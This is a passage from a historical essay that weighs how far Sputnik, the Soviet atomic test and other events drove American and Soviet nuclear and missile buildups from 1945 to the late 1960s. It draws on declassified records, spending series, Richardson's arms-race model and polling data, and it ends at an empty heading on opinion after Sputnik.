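Eisenhower's private remarks support the view that he was paying for public confidence. He told the council on 22 November that he still thought the manned bomber was a better weapon than the missile, and that missiles would matter more for their psychological effect. He asked McElroy to make sure the amounts were what security required "without reflecting excessive concern". When Nixon predicted that Congress would demand a crash programme, the president asked with a smile which party was likely to propose the tax increase to pay for it.

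### The Gaither report and what Eisenhower refused

The strongest case for a larger buildup came from a panel that Eisenhower had set up himself. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the council authorised several studies of a proposal to build shelters against nuclear attack (the State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the history). One went to the Security Resources Panel, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the Ford Foundation. More than ninety people took part in the study, which went well beyond shelters. The panel reported on 7 November, four days after the second Sputnik.

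The Security Resources Panel (1957) warned that the Soviets had probably overtaken the United States in ICBMs and might be able to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground by 1959. It called the next two years critical. Its first recommendation was to protect the bombers by getting perhaps 500 into the air within the radar warning time and by dispersing and sheltering the rest. It also asked for 600 ICBMs instead of 80, 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60, an earlier Polaris and larger forces for limited wars. These measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Another $25 billion would pay for air and missile defences and a national system of fallout shelters.

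Eisenhower thanked the panel for a "marvelous piece of work" but accepted little of it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he said that a group in the Kremlin could adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but that he could not. He also thought Sputnik might have helped get the country to face the problem. He wondered how long the report would stay secret, and the *Washington Post* published a summary in December.

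By mid-January 1958, the administration had added to its plans 50 of the 520 extra ICBMs the panel wanted and 60 of the 180 extra intermediate-range missiles. It had also agreed to speed up Polaris and spend more on bomber alert and dispersal. The panel's most urgent measures would have cost $2.87 billion in the first year. The November additions came to $1.44 billion, excluding pay increases, and some of that was for purposes the panel had given lower priority.

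The council discussed the shelters longest. On 16 January Leo Hoegh, the civil defence administrator, told it that they would cost $22.5 billion and might save 50 million lives. Eisenhower replied that casualties on the scale under discussion would mean the complete destruction of the United States, with or without shelters. Dulles feared that allies who could not afford shelters would abandon the alliance. Budget officials thought existing taxes could pay for the panel's most urgent measures, but that adding shelters would create a $19 billion deficit over five years. The council turned down the national programme, though it recorded that cost was not the deciding reason. In March it settled for research and a few prototypes, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on civil defence describes.

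McElroy said at the January meeting that people would support a large shelter programme only if the administration gave them "a terrific scare". The public was already worried three months after Sputnik, so scaring them would not have been difficult. Eisenhower and his advisers had an excellent pretext for a huge new programme, but they chose not to use it.

The Air Force did use the panel's report. In *ICBM Force Objectives*, an Air Force memorandum of 21 February 1958, General Charles McCorkle asked for 600 ICBMs by fiscal 1964: 90 Atlas, 110 Titan and 400 Minuteman. He listed the panel's recommendation of 600 first among his reasons, ahead of the number of targets. He called the total "a firm requirement", although the mix could change. By early 1959 the administration had approved nine Atlas squadrons and eleven Titan squadrons, which matched his figures for those two missiles exactly.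 Eisenhower was now receiving from the armed services a number he had declined to accept from a panel of civilians.

### New agencies and the education act

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), NASA and the National Defense Education Act all date from the months after Sputnik. They are the clearest additions to what existed before, but not all of them were entirely new.

The education act had the longest history. Eisenhower had proposed federal money for school buildings in each of the two previous years, and disputes over racial segregation had complicated both bills. His secretary of health, education and welfare, Marion Folsom, later recalled that before Sputnik the two of them had decided to turn to science and mathematics teaching, though he showed the cabinet his plan only after the launch. The bill went to Congress in January 1958 as a four-year programme costing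 $1.6 billion, and Eisenhower signed it in September after Congress had replaced its scholarships with loans. Folsom had a reason to claim foresight, but his account fits Eisenhower's earlier proposals. Sputnik probably secured the votes for an idea officials already had.

ARPA grew out of an argument about which service would control space. In November 1957 Eisenhower was willing to spend $100 million on military space projects but said the Air Force as such should not have one cent of it. McElroy placed all military space work under the new agency early in 1958. But in September 1959 the secretary of defence gave the Air Force responsibility for developing and launching all military space boosters, according to the USAF Historical Division's *An Air Force History*.

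Nobody in the administration seems to have had a plan for a civilian space agency before Sputnik. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower told Republican leaders that he would rather keep all space work in the Defence Department, and that he did not think the country had an enemy on the moon. Senators were already introducing bills to put space work under the Atomic Energy Commission or a new science department. His science advisers, led by Killian, persuaded him to build a civilian agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied flight since 1915. He sent Congress the proposal on 2 April and signed the resulting act on 29 July.

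Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, rejects this account of a reluctant president. He argues that Eisenhower was following a space policy he had begun years earlier and that Sputnik had no impact on policies already in place. The argument fits well with the reconnaissance satellites, which the Air Force was developing before October 1957, and with Eisenhower's wish to keep scientific and military satellites apart. It is less convincing for NASA. In February 1958 Eisenhower opposed the kind of agency he proposed in April, and the congressional bills that forced him to choose were a response to Sputnik.

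### The missile gap

Eisenhower's critics claimed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap". American intelligence estimates in 1957 and 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet ICBMs by the early 1960s. The analysts were estimating what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow gave the missiles enough priority, and they had very little evidence of actual deployment.

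Eisenhower had reasons to doubt the forecasts. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found missile tests but no preparations for deployment. In January 1958 Allen Dulles told the council that the Soviets had not tested an ICBM since early September. He could not say whether they had run into trouble, were satisfied with the missile or were hiding their tests. Eisenhower guessed that they were having "some missile trouble", because in his experience testing became more frequent as a weapon matured. Dulles suggested telling the public about the U-2, but the president would not risk exposing it.

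The photographs could not settle the question, because the planes had covered only part of a very large country. The Soviets shot down one of the planes in May 1960, and the flights over their territory ended. Three months later an American aircraft caught a capsule of film falling from the satellite Discoverer XIV. The film showed Soviet territory. The United States officially described Discoverer as a scientific programme to hide a spy satellite called Corona.

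In June 1961 American analysts thought the Soviets had between 50 and 100 ICBM launchers. In September, with better satellite coverage, they cut this to between 10 and 25 and expected no marked increase in the following months. The gap therefore favoured the United States, which had about as many Atlas missiles as the Soviets had ICBM launchers, several Polaris submarines at sea and a much larger bomber force.

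Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no sign of one, which embarrassed the White House. On 28 March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to pay for 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. He also replaced three planned squadrons of Minuteman missiles on trains with three larger squadrons in silos, and cancelled two Titan squadrons. In the budget of January 1962, four months after the September 1961 estimate, he asked for more Minuteman missiles and submarines. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titans and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines.

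Lehman attributes the scale of this buildup to the two Sputniks and to the first human spaceflight, by the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. Gagarin's flight cannot explain how the buildup began, because he flew on 12 April 1961, two weeks after Kennedy's first request. The belief that the Soviets had more missiles cannot explain the request of January 1962, because the administration no longer held that belief. Officials were not using it as a pretext either, since the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, had announced in October 1961 that American nuclear forces were superior.

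Sputnik may still have contributed through politics. It gave the Democrats an issue for three years, and Kennedy, who had promised to strengthen the missile forces, would have found it awkward to cut them. But he had other reasons to expand them. Minutemen in silos and missiles in submarines were much harder to destroy than bombers or the early Atlas missiles, and in the summer of 1961 he faced a Soviet threat to Western access to Berlin. Sputnik was at most one of several causes of the increases after 1960, and it can hardly have determined their size.

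### The growth in warheads

Lehman cites growth in the stockpile from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. Sputnik may not have caused this growth, because the plants that made the plutonium and enriched uranium for those weapons took years to build.

Nearly all of those plants were older than Sputnik. The United States built 14 large reactors to make plutonium for weapons, and 13 of them were running by the end of 1955. Its three uranium enrichment plants were in full operation by 1956. Truman had ordered most of this capacity between 1949 and 1952. Congress authorised the last reactor, at Hanford, in 1958. It started up at the end of 1963, by which time the stockpile had passed 28,000 warheads.

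According to year-by-year figures that the government later declassified, the United States had 18,638 nuclear weapons at the end of 1960, so half of the ten-year increase took place before Kennedy took office. The material for those weapons came from plants that were already operating when Sputnik went up.

The weapons added between 1957 and 1967 were mainly bombs for aircraft and shorter-range weapons, such as artillery shells, anti-aircraft missiles and depth charges. Warheads for long-range missiles made up less than an eighth of the increase. In 1967 the ICBMs carried one warhead each, and even if every Polaris missile had carried three, as the newest version did, the two forces together would have had about 3,000.

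Older plants made the growth possible, but Eisenhower or Kennedy could have limited it by storing the material or shutting reactors sooner than the government did in the mid-1960s. Designers were also learning to make weapons with less plutonium and uranium, so the same plants could supply material for more weapons each year. Alarm over Sputnik may have made it harder to order a slowdown. That is a much smaller claim than Lehman's totals suggest, and testing it would require the annual stockpile plans of the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission.

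## Soviet records: what drove Moscow's side of the buildup

Soviet leaders watched American weapons closely from 1945 on, and most of the information that moved them to act came from spies. Two public events, the bombing of Hiroshima and Truman's January 1950 announcement about the hydrogen bomb, also had clear effects. Much of the rest of the Soviet timetable depended on technical problems, above all the weight of the first hydrogen warheads. The published records are fullest for the years before 1954 and thinnest for the 1960s, when the Soviet missile force grew most.

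### The atomic bomb before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union had a uranium programme three years before Hiroshima. On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, told the Academy of Sciences to resume research on nuclear fission. The order, which the Wilson Center has posted as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), called for one new laboratory, enough separated uranium for experiments, and a report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

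On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945). The order put a Special Committee under Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, in charge of everything from uranium mines in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia to the production of bombs. It also made Beria responsible for spying on foreign atomic work, and it forbade outsiders to ask what the programme was doing.

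Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov write in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the events of 1945 forced the Soviet leaders into emergency measures. In April 1946 the leaders founded a weapons laboratory at Sarov, a settlement that then disappeared from Soviet maps. The laboratory could build without approved designs or cost estimates, while the American AEC was still asking Congress for that freedom in 1949. A June 1946 order required the laboratory to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. Although its scientists worked from stolen American designs, they missed the deadline by twenty months.

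At the least, Hiroshima greatly sped up the Soviet bomb project. Stalin would very probably have wanted a bomb anyway once he knew the Americans had one, but for three years during the war he had funded only a small project. After 1946 the project already had top priority for scarce money and materials, so the American decisions of 1947 to 1949 to make more bombs can have done little to speed it up.

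### The hydrogen bomb before and after Truman's announcement

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb also started with news from the United States. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* dates the first intelligence reports on the American Super to 1945. That October, *The Times* of London reported a physicist's claim that it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. Beria sent a man to Copenhagen to ask the physicist Niels Bohr about it, and Bohr replied that he thought a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". Soviet leaders kept their resources on the atomic bomb, though a small group under Yakov Zel'dovich began theoretical work on fusion in June 1946.

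On 13 March 1948 Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the Super, the American hydrogen bomb design, and by late April a translation had gone to Stalin. Stalin and his colleagues took it as evidence that the Americans might be about to make major advances. On 10 June they ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, with a deadline of 1 June 1949. The Academy's Physics Institute had 48 hours to set up a second group, led by Igor Tamm and including Andrei Sakharov.

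The Americans were nowhere near such advances, so the Soviet leaders were reacting to an American programme that hardly existed. Fuchs's papers described ideas from about 1946, and Los Alamos had done very little work on the Super since.

Their study soon produced its own design, the "Layer Cake", which Sakharov proposed in the autumn of 1948. The bomb would have alternating layers of deuterium and ordinary uranium. Fusion in the deuterium releases fast neutrons, which split uranium that could not sustain a chain reaction by itself. Vitaly Ginzburg, another member of Tamm's group, suggested replacing the deuterium with a solid compound of deuterium and lithium, which would make tritium inside the bomb as it exploded.

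In June 1949 the scientists drew up a research plan through the end of 1950. Beria made no new decision on it for almost eight months. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. The Special Committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. On 26 February the government ordered the scientists to build one by 1954, with the force of a million tons of TNT and a weight of no more than five tons.

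The speed of this response is good evidence that Truman's announcement caused the February order. The announcement probably brought the order forward by only a year or two, because two groups of theorists were already working on a promising design. Truman had acted largely because of the Soviet atomic test, so each government had now moved towards the hydrogen bomb after a public surprise from the other.

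The American tests that followed had uneven effects. The first took place in November 1952, and a month later Beria told his scientists to "marshal every effort". The government had already decided in December 1951 to test the Layer Cake in March 1953, but the scientists were not ready until August, five months late, despite Beria's order. The bomb exploded with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT.

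The huge American explosion of 1 March 1954 helped Soviet scientists more, because it showed them which line of research to pursue. Fear had little to do with this gain. Sakharov had suggested in 1949 that an atomic bomb might compress a separate hydrogen charge, but nobody had found a good way to do it, and the theorists had grown discouraged. They had just abandoned their version of the Super, and they knew that the Layer Cake could not produce an explosion like the American one, so they concluded that a two-stage bomb must work. Within weeks they realised that radiation from the first stage could compress the second, and in November 1955 they tested a bomb that used this method.

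### The rearmament of 1950 and 1951

Soviet conventional forces were growing too. Ojserkis's doctoral thesis, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, puts Soviet military spending at $15.5 billion in 1950, up about 16 per cent, and at $20.1 billion in 1951. The 1951 increase, almost 30 per cent, was the steepest between 1945 and 1970. The Soviet armed forces grew from 2.8 million men in 1948 to nearly 6 million by the spring of 1953. Czechoslovakia's army grew from 140,000 to 250,000 men in 1950 and 1951.

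Ojserkis believes Moscow was reacting to American rearmament. The Soviet leaders certainly knew about it. American newspapers printed the approximate size and location of new units, and Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy who ran the American desk at the British Foreign Office, probably passed on what Truman told the British prime minister in December 1950. The jump in Soviet spending came in the first full year after Truman's supplemental appropriations, which is consistent with Ojserkis's view.

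Other evidence makes the American influence on Soviet spending harder to measure. The spending figures are estimates that Ojserkis takes from the historian Paul Kennedy, and Soviet budget records might show different amounts. Spending was already rising before 1950, and the American buildup began only halfway through that year. Stalin had also approved the North Korean invasion, so he had reason to prepare for a wider war regardless of what Congress voted.

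In January 1951 Stalin told the Communist leaders of Eastern Europe to strengthen their armies. The historian David Holloway, whom Ojserkis cites, wonders whether Stalin expected Western spies to report the speech. A frightened Western Europe would have pressed the Americans to concentrate on its defence instead of escalating in Korea. Holloway admits that this is speculation.

### Why the R-7 was so large

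The Soviet missile programme grew out of a decree of May 1946 that ordered engineers to copy captured German rockets, as the space historian Siddiqi explains in *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*. On 13 February 1953, three weeks before he died, Stalin approved research on a missile that could reach the United States. The Wilson Center's *USSR Council of Ministers Decree, 'On the Plan of Scientific-Research Work'* (1953) specifies a range of at least 8,000 kilometres. Stalin's approval came a year before von Neumann's committee urged the US Air Force to speed up work on its Atlas missile.

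The design bureau of Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket engineer, planned a missile weighing up to 170 tons with a three-ton warhead. In October 1953, two months after the Layer Cake test, the official in charge of nuclear weapons, Vyacheslav Malyshev, raised the warhead's weight to 5.5 tons. Soviet scientists did not yet know how to build a hydrogen bomb that was both powerful and light, according to Missilery.info's *Intercontinental ballistic missile R-7 (8K71) / R-7A (8K74)*. With the heavier warhead, the planned missile would have flown only 5,500 kilometres, so Korolev had to redesign it. RussianSpaceWeb suggests that he welcomed the demand because it gave him an excuse to build a bigger rocket for space.

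The Soviet government ordered the new design, the R-7, on 20 May 1954, the same month the US Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority. Lighter warheads arrived too late to shrink the missile, which weighed 280 tons with its fuel when finished. In the Wilson Center's *Note by the CC CPSU Regarding the Arming of R-7 Rockets* (1956), Soviet officials reported that a two-stage charge would weigh 2,900 kilograms instead of 3,400 and explode with a third more force. By then, they could use the weight saving only to extend the missile's range by 200 to 300 kilometres.

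Eisenhower said at a 1960 National Security Council meeting that this history explained why the Soviets had built such large missiles. York agreed and added that the Soviets had frozen their designs earlier than the Americans had. Because the Atlas was smaller, the Americans had no comparable rocket for space.

The first R-7 took off on 15 May 1957 and flew normally for 70 seconds before it went off course. On 21 August another flew the full distance to the Kamchatka peninsula, although its dummy warhead broke up on the way down.

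### Sputnik as a late addition

Korolev had wanted for years to launch a satellite. Six days after the government ordered the R-7, he sent it a report by his colleague Mikhail Tikhonravov on how to build one. Siddiqi writes in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* that officials allowed some research and then largely ignored the subject.

The White House changed that on 29 July 1955, when it announced an American satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme due to start in July 1957. A month later Korolev got permission to use an R-7 to launch a satellite, over the objections of an artillery officer who wanted to finish testing the missile first. Korolev aimed to launch just before the research year began, and so before the Americans.

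In January 1956 the government approved an orbiting laboratory weighing more than a ton, but the project soon fell behind. In September the US Army fired a Jupiter C rocket with sand in its dummy top stage, and Korolev received a garbled report that the Americans had tried to launch a satellite. Siddiqi (2007), in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli*, calls that launch one of the main catalysts for Sputnik. Tikhonravov then proposed a much simpler satellite, little more than a radio and its batteries. One of Korolev's engineers called it "a disgrace to the design bureau", but the government approved it on 15 February 1957. The launch was planned for that spring but slipped to October because the R-7 was late.

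The launch that alarmed Americans was therefore partly a response to an American press announcement and a misunderstood American rocket test. Soviet leaders had not planned the launch as a show of military strength, and they were slow to see its value. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, took Korolev's call during a meeting in Kiev, listened to the satellite's beep on the radio and went to bed. His son Sergei, who was there, recalls in *We Shocked the World* that *Pravda* gave the news no more space the next morning than a report on the defence minister's visit to Yugoslavia.

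The foreign reaction to the first Sputnik changed minds in Moscow. Sergei Khrushchev writes that *Pravda* filled its front page with the satellite on 6 October, after the world's newspapers had done so. The Moscow Times' *Space race started with a cosmic blunder* (2017) puts the big report three days later. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) adds that the outcry in the American press persuaded the Soviets to go ahead with the second Sputnik. That launch alarmed Americans further.

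### Few missiles and fewer soldiers

The R-7 was a poor weapon. Crews had to load each missile with about 250 tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen, and they could not keep it fuelled because the oxygen boiled away. RussianSpaceWeb lists six launch pads for it, two of them at the test range, far too few for the force that American analysts had feared. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles in public but chose to wait for a better one, the R-16, which used storable fuels. The government had approved the R-16 in December 1956, ten months before Sputnik.

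Khrushchev also cut the armed forces. On 14 January 1960, six days before the R-7 officially entered service, he announced that they would shrink by a third, from 3.6 million men to 2.4 million. He argued that nuclear missiles had made such large forces unnecessary. The forces had been shrinking since 1955, so the policy was not new, but it shows that he did not respond to the American increases after Sputnik by expanding every part of the military.

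Khrushchev suspended the cuts in July 1961, citing Kennedy's higher defence spending. The American buildup had apparently changed a Soviet plan, but Khrushchev was also threatening Western access to Berlin at the time, and his generals had disliked the cuts from the start.

### What the Cuban crisis changed

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly because he had a few dozen ICBMs at most, while the United States had several times as many. Kennedy discovered the missiles in October and blockaded the island, and after a week Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again.

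The Soviet ICBM force then grew very quickly, and by about 1970 it was larger than the American force of 1,054. Part of this growth had begun before the crisis, although people often cite Kuznetsov's remark to explain it. R-16s were already entering service, and in April 1962 the government had ordered the R-36, a heavy missile that could carry a very large warhead.

The UR-100 is the best evidence that the Cuban missile crisis affected the Soviet buildup. The government ordered this light, fairly cheap missile in March 1963, five months after the crisis, and it became the most numerous Soviet ICBM. Without it, the Soviets could hardly have caught up with the United States so soon. But the UR-100 was also an obvious response to Minuteman, which Kennedy had been ordering in large numbers since 1961, and most of the deployment came after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. The crisis probably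 strengthened the case for a larger force. Whether it raised the planned total depends on how many missiles Soviet planners had already approved by October 1962, and records of this are scarce.

### Gaps in the archives

The atomic papers are by far the best of the Soviet records. Beria's Special Committee left about 1,700 files, which stayed closed for more than forty years. Goncharov and colleagues describe a 1995 presidential decree that ordered the publication of documents on nuclear weapons, but only for the years up to 1954. Siddiqi calls the seven documents he introduces on the ICBM a "brief and skeletal" record.

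The hydrogen bomb history also relies heavily on one man, Goncharov. He worked on the project from 1952, according to a note in his *Thermonuclear Milestones*, and is evidently proud of its success. His dates come from original documents and are probably sound, but his judgements about how far the Soviet scientists depended on espionage deserve more caution.

Soviet decrees also list tasks and deadlines but seldom reasons. The order of August 1945 does not mention Hiroshima. Historians have few Soviet counterparts to the minutes of Eisenhower's arguments with his advisers, so they must often infer Moscow's motives from the sequence of events or rely on memoirs such as Sergei Khrushchev's.

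## Spending statistics, arms-race models and opinion polls

Adjusted for inflation, American military purchases more than doubled between 1950 and 1951. They rose by less than 2 per cent in the year after Sputnik, and by 1960 they had fallen below their 1957 level. The sharp increase in total purchases therefore came with the Korean War, not with the first Soviet atomic test or Sputnik. These totals do not show, however, whether spending shifted from one kind of weapon to another.

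### Where the totals break

The table's dollar figures come from the economist Higgs (1988), who calculated military purchases for each calendar year in 1982 dollars. The shares of gross domestic product (GDP) come from *U.S. Defense Spending*, a compilation that appears to use fiscal years, so the Korean War increase shows up later in that column.

| Year | Purchases, billions of 1982 dollars | Outlays, per cent of GDP |
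|---|---|---|
| 1947 | about 45 | 5.5 |
| 1948 | 47.9 | 3.5 |
| 1949 | 59.2 | 4.8 |
| 1950 | 59.8 | 5.0 |
| 1951 | 134.7 | 7.3 |
| 1952 | 181.2 | 13.2 |
| 1953 | 189.2 | 14.2 |
| 1954 | 158.2 | 13.1 |
| 1955 | 143.4 | 10.8 |
| 1956 | 144.8 | 10.0 |
| 1957 | 153.3 | 10.1 |
| 1958 | 155.9 | 10.2 |
| 1959 | 152.6 | 10.0 |
| 1960 | 146.6 | 9.3 |

Purchases then rose to $163.3 billion in 1962 and fell to $150.9 billion in 1965, slightly less than in 1957. The economy kept growing, so military spending fell further as a share of GDP. It was about 7 per cent in 1965, when military spending was near $50 billion and GDP near $700 billion, both in 1965 dollars.

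Military purchases rose by almost a quarter in 1949, too early for the Soviet test to explain the increase. Truman had asked for a supplemental appropriation of more than $3 billion in March 1948, after the Communists took over Czechoslovakia. Higgs adds that General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, helped create a war scare with a telegram warning that war might come "with dramatic suddenness".

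Quarterly figures date the turning points more precisely. In *Federal Government Purchases of Goods and Services, National Defense for United States*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, military purchases reached an annual rate of $13.7 billion in the quarter of the Soviet test. They had fallen to $12.6 billion by the spring of 1950, then rose to $42.1 billion by the end of 1951.

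After the war, spending never returned to its old level. Higgs finds that it stayed between $143 billion and $163 billion from 1955 to 1965, a very large level shift from the range of $48 billion to $60 billion between 1948 and 1950. He does not count Kennedy's increase as a mobilisation, because it was only 11 per cent over two years and had disappeared by 1965.

Other series give different amounts but show the same timing. FRED's *Government consumption expenditures* puts defence at $19.0 billion in 1950, while the compilation has outlays of $13.7 billion, but both rise steeply in 1951. *Industry Evidence on the Effects of Government Spending* (Nekarda and Ramey 2010) gives defence figures that fall by nearly 4 per cent between 1958 and 1960. Comparing dollar amounts from two of these sources requires caution; *Don't just click 'download'* (Brauer 2019) discusses such data.

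Sputnik may have affected military spending even though the total stayed flat after 1957. The administration was trying to cut spending in the summer of 1957, and the total might have fallen sooner without the satellite. Spending on missiles, the part of the buildup most often attributed to Sputnik, could also have grown while other military spending shrank.

### Forecasts in the business press

Because outlays arrive late, a better test of a shock is how much it changed what people expected the government to spend. Ramey (2016), in *Defense News Shocks, 1889*, estimated these changes quarter by quarter from *Business Week* and daily newspapers, mostly avoiding official forecasts because they often came out late or understated the costs.

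For each quarter, Ramey compared the press's latest forecast of spending with its previous one. She added up the differences for all future years, discounted at the interest rate of the time. She meant to count only changes caused by political events abroad. The table combines the dollar values with the percentages from Ramey (2011), *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*. The percentages can be very large because they compare several years of extra spending with one year's GDP.

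| Quarter | Change in expected spending, billions of dollars | Per cent of GDP | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1949 | −2.0 | −0.75 | Lower budget ceiling |
| Spring 1950 | 7.7 | 2.8 | Arms for allies |
| Summer 1950 | 179.4 | 63.1 | Invasion of South Korea |
| Late 1950 | 124.0 | 41.1 | Chinese attack |
| Late 1957 | 10.3 | 2.2 | Sputnik |
| Early 1958 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Further defence increase |
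| Spring 1961 | 31.1 | 5.9 | Mostly the moon programme |

The figure for late 1949 is negative even though it covers the months after Truman announced the Soviet test. On 1 October *Business Week* predicted that the bomb would lead to more spending, that opposition in Congress to arms aid and extra aircraft would fade, and that even Truman might give in on a larger air force. By Christmas the magazine was reporting that "less fear of early war is reflected in defense planning". Ramey recorded a drop of $2 billion because Truman had lowered his ceiling from $15 billion to $13 billion. The Soviet test may still have raised expected spending, but if so, Truman's cuts outweighed the effect.

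The Korean figure illustrates the method. Before the invasion, the press expected spending of $15 billion a year, including aid to allies. Forecasts made over the summer averaged $28.7 billion for fiscal 1951, $38 billion for 1952, $38.8 billion for 1953 and $34.7 billion a year after that. Ramey assumed the increase would last through fiscal 1960. The extra spending adds up to about $198 billion, or $179.4 billion after discounting at 2.3 per cent. At the end of September, *Business Week*, like the drafters of NSC 68/1, expected that "a quick end to the fighting in Korea" would make no real difference to the figures.

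Ramey assumed that without Sputnik, spending would have stayed at $38 billion a year. After the launch, the press expected it to rise from $38.6 billion in fiscal 1958 to $43 billion in fiscal 1961, which gives a shock of $10.3 billion. The two Korean shocks together were almost thirty times as large.

Even $10.3 billion may be too high, because it assumes that spending would otherwise have stayed flat at $38 billion. In November 1956 Pentagon officials had told *Business Week* that they expected spending to rise by at least $1 billion a year. With a baseline that grows by $1 billion a year from $38 billion, Ramey's method gives only about $4.8 billion for Sputnik. The right baseline depends on whether the economy measures of 1957 would have lasted, which the press could not know.

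Nearly all of the $31.1 billion for spring 1961 is the cost of going to the moon, which the government did not count as defence. Sputnik had helped start the race to the moon, so its largest effect on federal spending may have been outside the military budget.

Ramey describes the series as an approximation that required many judgement calls. It predicts actual spending well only when the data include a large war. For 1947 to 2008, it accounts for 55 per cent of the variation in the growth of defence spending. From 1955 onwards, a period that includes Sputnik but not the Korean War, it accounts for 8 per cent. The Sputnik figure is a useful record of what the press expected but a poor guide to what the government later spent.

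### Richardson's arms-race equations

To say what a shock does to a race, one needs some idea of how the rivals respond to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who studied the arms buildup before the First World War, wrote a simple model of this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of the two sides, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those arms grow. k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each side back. g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

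Suppose a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 10, with time in years. When both sides have 50 units of arms, each equation gives 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0, so neither side's stock changes. In general, the first side settles at (kh + bg)/(ab − kl) if ab is greater than kl. If kl is greater, the two sides' reactions to each other outweigh the restraint of cost, and the race never settles.

If one side suddenly acquires 10 extra units and nothing else changes, it has more than it is willing to maintain. At first it cuts its arms by 5 units a year, while its rival adds 3. In a separate case, an alarming event permanently raises both g and h from 10 to 14. The table shows both cases.

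| Years later | First side after its one-time jump | Its rival | Each side if g and h rise to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 51.8 | 53.6 |
| 2 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| 5 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 62.6 |
| 10 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 67.3 |

After the jump, both sides gradually return to 50. If they had still been building up towards 50, the same jump would have brought them there sooner, which is a timing shift. Raising g and h takes both sides to 70, which is a level shift. A shock could also make the rivals more sensitive to each other. If k and l rose from 0.3 to 0.4, both sides would end at 100.

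Raising k and l to about 0.36, with g and h still at 10, also takes both sides to 70. An observer who saw only the final totals could not tell whether the rise came from new hostility or from closer attention to the rival's weapons.

Researchers have often used the model, but *Arms Race Modeling* reports that it has seldom given satisfactory results with real budgets. The study tested whether, in twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racers, one country's past spending helped to predict the other's, beyond what the other's own past spending already predicted. In most pairs it did not. Work on the United States and the Soviet Union has had the same difficulty. Later modellers added game theory, gradual adjustment towards a planned stock of weapons, and expectations about the rival's next move, but none of these has worked very well by itself.

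The rivals could have reacted to each other even if their budgets were unrelated. The Soviet government ordered a hydrogen bomb less than a month after Truman's announcement of January 1950, but one weapons project hardly changes a national budget. A government may also respond to a rival's plans years before the rival spends the money, or to plans that exist only in a mistaken intelligence report. The Soviet figures are also uncertain because Western researchers had to estimate most of them.

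The small number of events is the hardest limit to get around. Annual data from 1947 to 1965 give 19 observations for each country, and each equation needs three coefficients. That might be enough if the coefficients stayed the same, but the question is whether shocks changed them. To let Sputnik change g, a researcher would have to estimate the change from a single launch, and the estimate would also absorb the effects of the 1957–58 recession and anything else that happened at the time. The Soviet test, NSC-68 and the start of the Korean War fall within ten months, so annual figures cannot separate their effects.

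### Opinion after the Soviet test

Surveys are a more direct way to look for alarm, but there is little survey evidence from 1949 and 1950. *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (Kriesberg and Klein, 1980) summarises national polls going back to 1937. The share of Americans who wanted to spend less on defence rose in the late 1940s, though it never passed 35 per cent after the war. It fell when the Korean War began and stayed near 20 per cent through the 1950s.

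Public opinion and the budget shifted at about the same time, with the Korean War. The opinion trend is too coarse to rule out a brief scare in the autumn of 1949, but it suggests that Truman faced no lasting public demand for rearmament that winter. The people pressing him hardest then were senators, physicists and officials, many of whom were arguing in secret.

Polls taken after the invasion of South Korea show that fear of the Soviet Union did not lead Americans to approve every use of force. In August 1950, Gallup found that they opposed using the atomic bomb in Korea by 60 per cent to 28. Gallup also reported that 67 per cent of respondents in a 1951 survey thought the United States should use the bomb first in an all-out war with Russia. Because both polls were taken during the Korean War, they cannot isolate the effect of the Soviet test on public opinion.

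### Opinion after Sputnik

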